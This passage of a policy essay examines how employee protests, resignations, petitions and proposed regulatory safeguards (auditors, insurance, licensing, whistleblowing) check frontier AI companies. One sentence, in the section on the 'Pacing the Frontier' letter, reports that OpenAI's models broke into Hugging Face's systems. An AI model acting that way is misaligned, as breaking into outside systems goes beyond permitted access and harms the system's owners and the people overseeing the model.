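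Foreign employees take a bigger risk. An engineer on an H-1B, the usual American work visa for specialists, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country.

Layoffs make employees easier to intimidate. An engineer who resigned from Google in protest in 2018 told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that she thought cost-cutting had since weakened employees, and that they had never organised well because companies had treated them so well. Late in 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter warning that the company's AI would do "staggering damage" to democracy, jobs and the planet (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). Amazon had announced 14,000 office job cuts about a month earlier, and announced 16,000 more about two months later. As AI does more of the coding,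 the engineers who remain may have less influence.

Companies can also punish organisers or make organising harder. The former Google engineer said the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the 2018 protests. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but gives much less protection to those who object to a product or customer.

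In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had pressed for AI systems that people could monitor. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for speaking out. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that the company had suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside safety researcher, and that some had used disappearing messages to talk to that person. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs. But employees who want to organise across companies have to talk to outsiders, and they now have reason to fear that a private chat could get them fired.

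### What Abdalla counted

Abdalla searched American newspapers up to March 2025 for actions by employees of Google and Microsoft, and found 153. Anonymous leaks made up 22% of them, mild internal protests such as petitions another 22%, and lawsuits 16%. Most of the actions were not about harmful uses of technology. The largest group, 28%, concerned pay, benefits and employment status, while pro-Palestinian and anti-war actions together made up 14%.

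The number of recorded employee actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. Employees may have become more afraid of punishment, or newspapers may have lost interest in covering the actions. Abdalla acknowledges that the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

He also says that successes have become rarer, and blames this partly on harsher retaliation and on contracts that a company can't cancel when its employees object. His data don't record how each action ended, so he bases the claim of a decline on a comparison between a few famous victories in 2018 and the protests that followed. The claim fits the best-known cases at Google, but some employees of Microsoft and OpenAI got part of what they wanted more recently.

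Abdalla asked current and recent activists at Google and Microsoft to compare the effectiveness and risk of 37 actions. They rated strikes and disruptive protests as the most effective forms of protest, and also the riskiest. They thought resigning was very risky for what it achieved, but that resigning publicly achieved much more than leaving quietly, at little extra risk. Only five people completed the whole exercise, and the ratings reflect experienced activists' opinions rather than measured results. Abdalla supports the activists and argues that they need a more radical wing.

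### Google and the Pentagon, 2018

In March 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping with Project Maven, which at the time used AI to analyse video from military drones. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. In October it withdrew from bidding for a much larger Pentagon cloud computing contract.

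Google had changed its behaviour as well as its words, but it gave up little money immediately because the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first. Its executives had hoped for much more later. The protest did not stop the military from using AI on drone video. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. The replacement argument was therefore correct about the project, although the employees had achieved most of what they asked of Google.

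In August 2018, the press revealed Project Dragonfly, Google's secret plan for a censored search engine in China. Employees circulated another letter, some resigned, and Google told the US Senate in July 2019 that it had ended the project. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end the rule that forced full-time employees to take disputes to private arbitration.

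Even some organisers doubted that employees could sustain this kind of protest. Belfield quotes two anonymous employees who wrote, while circulating the Dragonfly letter, that "individual employees organizing against the latest dubious project cannot be our only safeguard". They had learned of the project only through a leak, and employees would have to find out about the next one before they could oppose it.

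Google removed its promise not to build weapons in February 2025, after six years and eight months, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web. The company had returned to military work well before that, and won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022. The employees had obtained a policy that Google could change without consulting them.

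### The Pentagon letters of 2026

In February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. More than 200 people had signed by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 had signed by 10 March.

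The demand made strategic sense. The Pentagon expected that if one company refused, another would accept, so it could punish the one that refused. A joint refusal would have removed that option. But OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the evening of 27 February.

After the deal, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and OpenAI added its term against domestic surveillance. Employees can claim some credit for that term, but nobody can separate their influence from the customers'. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. They signed as individuals, so the brief did not stop their employers from selling what Anthropic had refused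 to sell.

On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, sent a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject a deal for classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, as Bloomberg reported in *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). About a thousand people eventually signed the letter, and Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

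The contract says that the military should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them also read the contract as requiring Google to remove safety settings that block lawful uses. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful". Another researcher there said that many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them, which would limit support for any petition against it.

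Several things had changed since 2018. Google's rivals had already accepted similar terms, so its managers could argue that a refusal would achieve nothing. The government's treatment of Anthropic had also just shown how much a refusal could hurt a company. And AI had become central to Google's business, while in 2018 the company could drop one small contract and carry on much as before.

### Protests over Israel

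In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Some employees of both companies demanded that the contract be cancelled because they feared the Israeli military would use the technology against Palestinians. On 16 April 2024, protesters occupied Google offices in New York and California for several hours, and police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 50 in all. Google said they had disrupted their colleagues' work, but some of those fired said they had only been watching the protest.

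Google and Amazon kept the contract. According to Israeli press reports from 2021, its terms bar the companies from ending the service in response to boycott pressure, which is the kind of clause Abdalla has in mind. Google said that Nimbus was not for highly sensitive military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Employees had little chance of checking this, because a cloud company usually can't see what its customers store.

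Microsoft employees achieved more. They had protested for more than a year against the company's contracts with the Israeli military, and Microsoft had fired several of them. In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. That August, the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Protesters then occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. On 25 September he announced that the company had cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

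This restricted a powerful customer, but much more narrowly than the protesters wanted. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere soon after the *Guardian* article appeared, so the surveillance may have continued with another supplier.

The article probably mattered more than the occupation, since Smith said it gave Microsoft information that the company could not have obtained by itself. But the reporters relied partly on leaked company documents and sources inside Microsoft, so employees may have contributed more by talking to journalists than by protesting. The protests could also have made the article harder for the company to ignore.

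### When OpenAI's employees overruled its board

OpenAI's staff won the most complete victory on 21 November 2023, when they got their chief executive, Sam Altman, reinstated. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had dismissed him four days earlier, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any employee who wanted to follow. During the negotiations, techyes' *Openai exec to employees our number one goal remains to reunify openai* (2023) reported that hundreds had signed a pledge to leave unless the board reinstated him. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. The board agreed to bring Altman back, and most of its members left.

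The employees had nearly every advantage that bargaining theory recommends. Hardly anyone could replace them, almost all of them had joined, and a rich company had promised to hire them, so the threat cost them little. No other petition at a frontier AI company has come close to the same share of the staff:

| Petition | Signatures | Share of employees | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | over 3,000 | about 4% | Let the contract end |
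| OpenAI, Altman's return, 2023 | over 700 | over 90% | Gave in within five days |
| Google, classified military work, 2026 | about 1,000 | about 0.5% | Signed the deal |

(The shares use Google's total workforce of about 85,000 in 2018 and 190,000 in 2026.)

OpenAI's employees may have had good reasons. The board explained its decision very badly, and many people thought it was destroying the company. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust, and did not find that worries about product safety had caused it. But the employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened an upcoming sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

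Whatever their motives, the employees defeated the board, which was supposed to put the public's interest before the company's. A future board that wanted to stop a dangerous but profitable release would have to consider whether the staff would leave. Employee power therefore helps the public only when most of the employees, or at least the essential ones, want what the public needs, and employees with valuable shares may want the release.

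### A petition that employers supported

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, employees of several frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately slow automated AI development if necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 a week later. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

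The signatories wanted it to be possible for companies to slow down later, with a third party able to verify that everyone was doing so. That would ease the prisoner's dilemma the companies face. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

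The employers agreed with the letter, so it did not show whether employees could make them do something they didn't want to do. On 28 August, a month after the letter appeared, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, which was consistent with the letter.

The letter did bring the subject to politicians' attention. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced his support in his office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), and called for mandatory rules. By the start of December, Congress had not passed any. The letter may also have made it easier for Amodei, Altman and Hassabis to support a slower pace in September, since many of their own researchers had already raised the idea.

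*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories made on the first day, has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Almost a quarter of the signatories therefore withheld their names from a letter that a chief executive had also signed. Some may only have wanted to avoid publicity, but the high share suggests that many more would stay silent about something their employer opposed.

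### The president's donations

OpenAI employees had more success against their president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, the super PAC that attacked Alex Bores, and had promised another $25 million. At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to explain the company's relationship with the group.

OpenAI responded on 1 June with a public statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which stressed that the company had given no money to any super PAC and that Brockman was acting for himself. Some employees were pleased. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* pointed out that the statement didn't mention that Lehane had advised on the creation of Leading the Future. It also reported that the director of an affiliated nonprofit had named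 OpenAI as one of his funders, which both OpenAI and the group denied.

Employees also criticised OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks, OpenAI withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. The timing suggests that the employees had some influence, though OpenAI may also have decided that supporting the first bill was bad politics.

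Seven employees then gave more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed partly to oppose Leading the Future, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of this and at least $228,000 more to other groups and candidates. The donations could embarrass Brockman, but by the end of June Guardrails had raised only about $742,000, while Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised $75.8 million, roughly a hundred times as much.

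In September Brockman told colleagues in an internal message that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here", and that he and his wife had no plans to give more "at this time". Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* quoted the message, which the *New York Times* had obtained. Employees had warned on OpenAI's internal chat that the donations were hurting the company's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), which summarised a Semafor report on leaked messages.

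The $25 million that Brockman did not give equals about a third of what the super PAC Leading the Future had raised by June, so the concession went well beyond a change of tone. The company lost no customers or products by making it. Brockman could still give the money later, and he could not take back the first $25 million. In October the super PAC was still spending on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

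### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly in early September. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race.

Other researchers had left with similar warnings but attracted less attention. This time, two senior people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he said (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

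Employees at several companies urged their executives to pause, according to a *New York Times* report in The Irish Times. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace that Saturday, a few days after Coxon's post. The essay was 3,800 words long and he may have started it before the post, so Coxon may only have affected its timing. Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations. These were all statements made within a week, and at that point no company had postponed anything because of Coxon.

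David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's criticism carries weight because he knew how the reports were written, but it gave outsiders little to investigate.

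Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon's resignation became news. It aims to help workers act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". Unlike a single resignation, an organisation like this could preserve contacts and knowledge between crises, and members at different companies could compare what their managers tell them. But to enforce a commitment, it would need enough essential staff willing to stop work, and signatures alone don't prove that it has them.

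On 24 November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep such models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

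Six days later Anthropic announced its six-week training delay, though it may have decided on it before the Axios report appeared. The report is useful evidence that employees knew about a possible danger and were willing to object, but it doesn't show that they could have stopped their companies from training the next model.

### Whether cautious employees should leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, urged employees who care about safety to resign.

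The simplest argument for leaving is that an employee's work helps the company go faster, whatever her private views. Her presence may also reassure regulators, customers and new recruits that careful people are in charge. Some former employees add a moral argument. Abdalla cites Hasan Ibraheem, a former Google software engineer, who decided that he shared responsibility for the company's military contracts even though he did not work on them. Ibraheem advises colleagues to quit, or to get themselves fired, as loudly as possible.

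The usual argument against resigning is that it leaves decisions to less cautious people. Suppose 20 of the 100 people on a project would refuse a dangerous order. They resign now, and the company hires 20 replacements, only one of whom would refuse. When the order comes, one person refuses it instead of 20. Those who leave also lose access to information and to decision-makers. Mishkin asked employees who stayed to think about "how to use your leverage in staying".

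In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks. OpenAI lost one of its most senior internal critics, as people who favour staying over resigning would have predicted. But he had been unable to get what his team needed while he was there, so it is hard to say how much influence he gave up by leaving.

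Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020, partly because they disagreed about safety, and founded Anthropic as a competitor. The activists in Abdalla's study rated this kind of exit as effective and not very risky. In 2026 Anthropic kept two limits on military use that OpenAI would not insist on, and it gave worried OpenAI employees another place to work. It also became one of the strongest competitors in the race that its founders were worried about.

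Employees who stay so that they can refuse at the decisive moment may overestimate how likely they are to do so, as the Amsterdam experiment suggests. After two more years at a company, they will also have more shares to lose and more practice at accepting compromises. But Milgram's participants refused far more often after seeing others refuse, so cautious colleagues who stay together may be more likely to refuse than any of them would be alone.

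Coxon's case suggests that employees who resign and employees who stay can support each other. He could speak freely because he had left Anthropic, and Hubinger and Marks could confirm much of what he said because they still worked there. If they had resigned too, Anthropic would have had two fewer senior critics inside.

Whether to stay or resign should also depend on the job. A researcher who makes models more capable speeds up the race while she stays, and may never be asked to approve anything. Someone who tests models before release speeds it up less, and a less careful replacement might miss a dangerous result or agree to overlook it. Bengio's advice therefore applies more strongly to the researcher than to the tester, unless managers have already stopped listening to the tester.

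## Proposals to make these safeguards more dependable

A tester who stays at a frontier AI company still needs managers who will listen to her, or officials who can act if the managers won't. Most proposals to provide either address only one or two of the four conditions (knowledge, will, power and time). Other industries tried several of these proposals long before AI.

### A seat for public-interest groups

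Inspectors who deal with the same company for years learn to cooperate with it, which often fixes problems faster than lawsuits do, but also makes capture easy. Rotating the inspectors would help, but a company has less reason to keep a promise to an inspector it will never see again. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, proposed keeping the relationship and adding a third party. A public-interest group, such as a consumer organisation, would see what the regulator sees, sit in on its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to go to court.

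The group's presence mainly makes the regulator more willing to enforce the rules, because the group could object if an official quietly gave way. The group doesn't need to attend every meeting. In the early 1980s, an Australian consumer federation could send people to only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. The standards body still warned it when other committees took up safety questions, because the federation would probably have found out anyway and caused political trouble.

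Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical". *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, so the group given the new seat might not serve the public either. Somebody has to choose that group, and companies would try to influence the choice. This is already a practical problem in AI, where half the donations to Public First Action, a leading campaigner for safety rules, had come from Anthropic. Ayres and Braithwaite mention a scheme that would give every citizen a voucher to assign to a group of their choice.

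The group would also need a legal right to documents, because regulators also withhold them. The European Commission refused to release a large social media company's assessment of its own risks, and the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) led to a finding of maladministration.

### Cooling-off periods and disclosure

A cooling-off period stops former officials from lobbying their old colleagues for a set time. Former US senators must wait two years, and former House members one. The aim is to keep officials willing to act by making a lenient regulator less valuable to a future employer.

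Fixed-length bans on lobbying by former aides are probably too short, since lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost revenue only when that senator left office. An aide who waits a year loses little if the senator stays for ten. A ban that lasted until the senator left would fit the evidence better, but it would be very harsh on the aide.

Lobbying bans also restrict contact with officials more than they restrict advice. A former senator can spend a two-year ban telling a company's lobbyists whom to call and what to say. France's ethics authority told Cédric O, the former minister who joined Mistral, not to lobby the French government for three years, but in 2023 the government appointed him to its committee on generative AI.

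Disclosure rules help outsiders track lobbying. European commissioners publish their meetings with lobbyists, so a journalist can at least see that a proposal changed soon after a meeting, whereas American lobbying reports don't name the officials whom lobbyists met. Wei and colleagues recommended more transparency and stricter ethics rules for AI policy, though neither helps much if nobody reads the records.

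Cooling-off rules have a more serious drawback. A researcher who could earn millions at an AI company may turn down a government job that limits where she can work next, and agencies already have too few people who understand the models.

### Regulators with their own experts and money

The Next Web (2021) reported that Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee, wanted a new regulator staffed by experts on algorithms. Such an agency could run safety tests itself instead of asking the companies whether the tests were adequate. Its officials would know more and have less reason to defer to the industry.

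The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant and limits how long each can stay at one site. The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees.

Charging the industry a fee would spare the agency a yearly fight for money in the legislature, but a regulator funded this way loses income if companies can leave it for another. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American bank regulator, was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, and lenders could switch regulators. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched to it in March 2007, shortly before the financial crisis. Congress abolished the Office after the crisis. A compulsory levy on every frontier AI company, with no choice of regulator, would avoid this problem.

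Agency pay is harder to fix. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist, put the pay of standout AI researchers at $5 million or more a year, which no agency can match. Agencies may not have to, because testing a model takes different skills from building one, and Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited researchers from leading AI companies. Agency staff would still need information from the industry, so some industry influence is inevitable, as *Making Good Financial Regulation* (2021) points out.

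### Auditors whom the companies do not choose

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to hire outside auditors, who measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. An auditor could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, which was usually less than proper measurements would have cost, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

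Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants. For a random half of them:

- the researchers assigned an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work
- technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements
- from the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy

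Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the limit. The new system cut false reports by 80%, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the difference did not come from picking better people. The plants then polluted less, and the largest cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

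The experiment made all its changes at once, so it can't separate the effect of the central fund from that of the repeat visits. Duflo and colleagues had weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, lets the largest platforms choose and pay their own auditors. AlgorithmWatch warned that auditors might please the platforms to keep their contracts. The first auditor of X, the social network, nevertheless reported that it had "not seen evidence" of robust risk assessments, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). X then hired another firm, which withheld judgment on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have had other reasons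 to switch, but auditors that want to keep their clients will have noticed that it replaced a critical one.

The FRONTIER Act would require independent verification, and the companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors. Given what happened in Gujarat, the first question about either arrangement is who assigns and pays the auditors.

The Gujarat experiment would be hard to copy for AI. A technician can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is too dangerous to release. Repeat checks would work better on narrow claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported. Auditors also only provide information. Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a plant, and AI auditors would need to report to a body with similar powers.

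### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability gives injured people the power to sue and makes a company pay for the harm it causes to others. This gives the company a reason to be careful even when no official is watching, although it can't pay more than it has.

Requiring AI developers to insure against all the damage their products might cause could give them a financial reason to test for safety. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a product with a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in damage, and $60 million of testing would halve that chance. Testing would reduce the expected damage by $100 million (0.5% of $20 billion). But it would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $25 million, because the company can lose at most $5 billion, so it would skip the tests. If the law made it insure the full $20 billion, and the insurer charged a premium equal to the expected damage,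 testing would cut the premium from $200 million to $100 million, and the company would test. It would also pay before any accident rather than after one, as with a lawsuit.

Insurers have a financial interest in safety, and Ayres and Braithwaite cite examples of them pushing for tough product standards because they would have to pay for accidents.

Nuclear power shows both the promise and the limits of requiring insurance. In 1957 American insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, so Congress required operators to buy insurance, promised additional public money, and capped the total that victims could claim. Today each site carries $500 million of private cover. If an accident caused more damage than that, every reactor operator in the country would have to contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total cover to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a stake in how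 the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own body to inspect and grade plants.

The cap is still far too low for the worst case. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion. AI would be even harder to insure, since insurers have no long record of accidents to base prices on, and nobody could collect on a policy against human extinction. Liability also does little to prevent a harmful use that the government wants. Congress gave the telephone companies immunity in 2008, and it could do the same for an AI supplier.

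### Employee directors and works councils

Brookings suggests that employees of AI companies should press for an elected seat on the board, or for a works council, a body of elected staff that management must consult. Either would give employees some power without their having to organise a new petition for each dispute. Directors might also hear warnings that managers had not passed on.

German law has long required companies with more than 2,000 employees to let staff elect half of the supervisory board, though a chair chosen by shareholders can break a tie. German law also lets works councils block some decisions, such as the use of software to monitor employees, but they have no veto over what the company sells.

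There is little evidence that putting employees on company boards slows companies down. When the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies on either side of a change in the law, those with employee directors invested more and were no less profitable. But employees held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board throughout the nine years of emissions cheating. Nobody has shown that those directors knew about it, so a board seat evidently doesn't guarantee that employees will learn of wrongdoing.

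Employee directors also represent employees, whose interests can differ from the public's. When OpenAI's staff demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023, a director they had elected would almost certainly have voted to reinstate him.

### A licence and a duty to refuse

American states license engineers and generally require one to approve the plans for a public building with a personal seal. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code requires engineers to put public safety first. If someone overrules them in a way that endangers life, they must tell their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. An engineer who seals a dangerous design can lose her licence. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers after walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people.

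A duty like this makes an engineer more willing to refuse harmful work, and requiring her seal gives her the power to block it. The duty also weakens the argument that refusing is pointless because someone else will do the work, since a replacement who agreed would risk losing their licence too.

In medicine, for example, the American Medical Association's code of ethics forbids doctors to take part in executions. In February 2006 a federal judge allowed California to execute Michael Morales by its usual method only if a medical expert made sure that he was unconscious. Two anaesthetists agreed to attend but withdrew hours beforehand, when they learned that they might have to intervene. California could not find a licensed professional to carry out an alternative method either. It has not executed anyone since, though later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium also contributed. Other states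 have found doctors willing to take part.

Most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, including most of those who design aircraft, rockets and cars. A licence for AI engineers would have little force unless the law also required a particular person's signature before a release. Otherwise a manager could ask someone else to sign, as happened at Morton Thiokol before the Challenger launch.

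Licensing depends on agreement within the profession about what is safe. Structural engineers can calculate the load on a walkway, but AI researchers disagree about whether their strongest models are dangerous. A licensing board might also protect its members from competition, as Stigler would have expected. And a duty to refuse *unsafe* work would not cover a surveillance system that works as the customer intends, just as licensed engineers have designed weapons for generations without breaking their code.

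### What followed Frances Haugen's disclosures

Employees can give legislators knowledge they lack, and a law can protect employees and make a company act on what they report. Haugen's case is a good test of how well this works because several governments received much the same evidence within a few weeks.

In her written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen wrote that "almost no one outside of Facebook knows what happens inside Facebook". She compared regulating the company to regulating cars by watching them drive down the highway. CBS News reported that the company's internal research indicated that Instagram, which it also owns, worsened suicidal thoughts and eating disorders in some teenage girls. According to the European Parliament's *Frances Haugen to MEPs*, the company's public claims often contradicted such research. The company, now called Meta,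 has denied wrongdoing.

| Where | Before her disclosures | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Digital Services Act proposed, December 2020 | Adopted, October 2022 |
| United Kingdom | Plans published, April 2019; draft bill, May 2021 | Online Safety Act, 2023 |
| California | A British code for children's services to copy | Design code law, 2022; blocked by a judge in 2023 |
| US Congress | No agreed bill | No broad law by December 2026 |
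| US state attorneys general | Existing consumer protection laws | Investigation, 2021; lawsuit, 2023; proposed settlement, 2026 |

Haugen probably caused neither of the European laws, since both were already in progress, but she may have made them stronger. Alexandra Geese, who helped negotiate the Digital Services Act, said the leak "finally gives us insights we need to effectively legislate" (Geese and Schaldemose, *Joint statement Alexandra Geese/Christel Schaldemose on the relevance of the Facebook leaks*). The Act gives researchers a right to some of the platforms' data (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, *Seeing in the dark*, 2026), and access to data was Haugen's central request. In Britain, the chair of the committee examining the draft bill cited her evidence that Facebook's own systems steered people toward harmful material (House of Commons, *Draft Online Safety Bill Report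 Debate*, 2022). The sponsor of California's law thanked her for coming to speak to legislators (Los Angeles Times, 2022).

Congress had the same documents. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by a huge margin in 2024, but the bill stalled, according to Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026). In June 2026 the House passed a version without the Senate's "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate bill's main sponsors rejected that version. On 30 September Senator Rand Paul blocked the Senate bill, arguing that the duty would push platforms to remove lawful speech, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. By then legislators knew about the harm and most wanted to act, but they disagreed about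 what to require, which more documents would not have settled.

The states could act under existing law. Haugen's lawyers gave documents to several of them, and a group of attorneys general opened an investigation in November 2021 (The Day, *Coalition of state attorneys general opens investigation of Instagram's impact on children*). The case reached trial in August 2026, where another former employee, Arturo Béjar, testified that harm to young users was much more common than the company had admitted. Meta settled in the second week. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), it agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years, limit minors to two hours a day unless a parent allows more, and take on an independent auditor who can speak to the attorneys general directly. A judge still had to approve the deal in early November.

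Almost five years after Haugen spoke, insiders and officials together forced Meta, one of the world's richest companies, to promise changes to its products. The settlement binds only Meta, whose chief legal officer said the settlement's success depended on other platforms doing the same. Forty-five attorneys general asked Congress in November to pass the Senate bill and extend protection beyond the settlement, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*.

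### When a stronger check makes things worse

Every new check creates another position that an industry can try to influence. A public-interest group needs donors, an auditor needs clients, and a licensing board needs members of the profession to sit on it. Several checks help only if the same company doesn't pay for all of them.

Keeping the industry at a distance also has drawbacks. Reiss (2012) argues that companies can help regulators avoid unintended damage, and that a close relationship sometimes serves the public. Whether it does in a given case is an empirical question. An agency that refused to meet AI companies might write a rule that blocked a harmless product and missed a dangerous one.

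Checks can also delay things people need. After thalidomide injured children, Congress required proof that drugs worked. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that this requirement had cut the number of new drugs introduced each year by more than half. Other researchers thought some of the decline would have happened anyway, since fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because newspapers covered the children thalidomide injured, but nobody can name the patients who died waiting for a drug.

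If an AI model that detects cancer would save 1,000 lives a month, delaying it three months for an audit that finds nothing wrong would lead to 3,000 avoidable deaths. That is a reason to base the strictness of checks on how bad and how reversible a failure would be. A hospital can stop using a faulty cancer detector, but nobody can recall a model once someone has stolen it and put it online.
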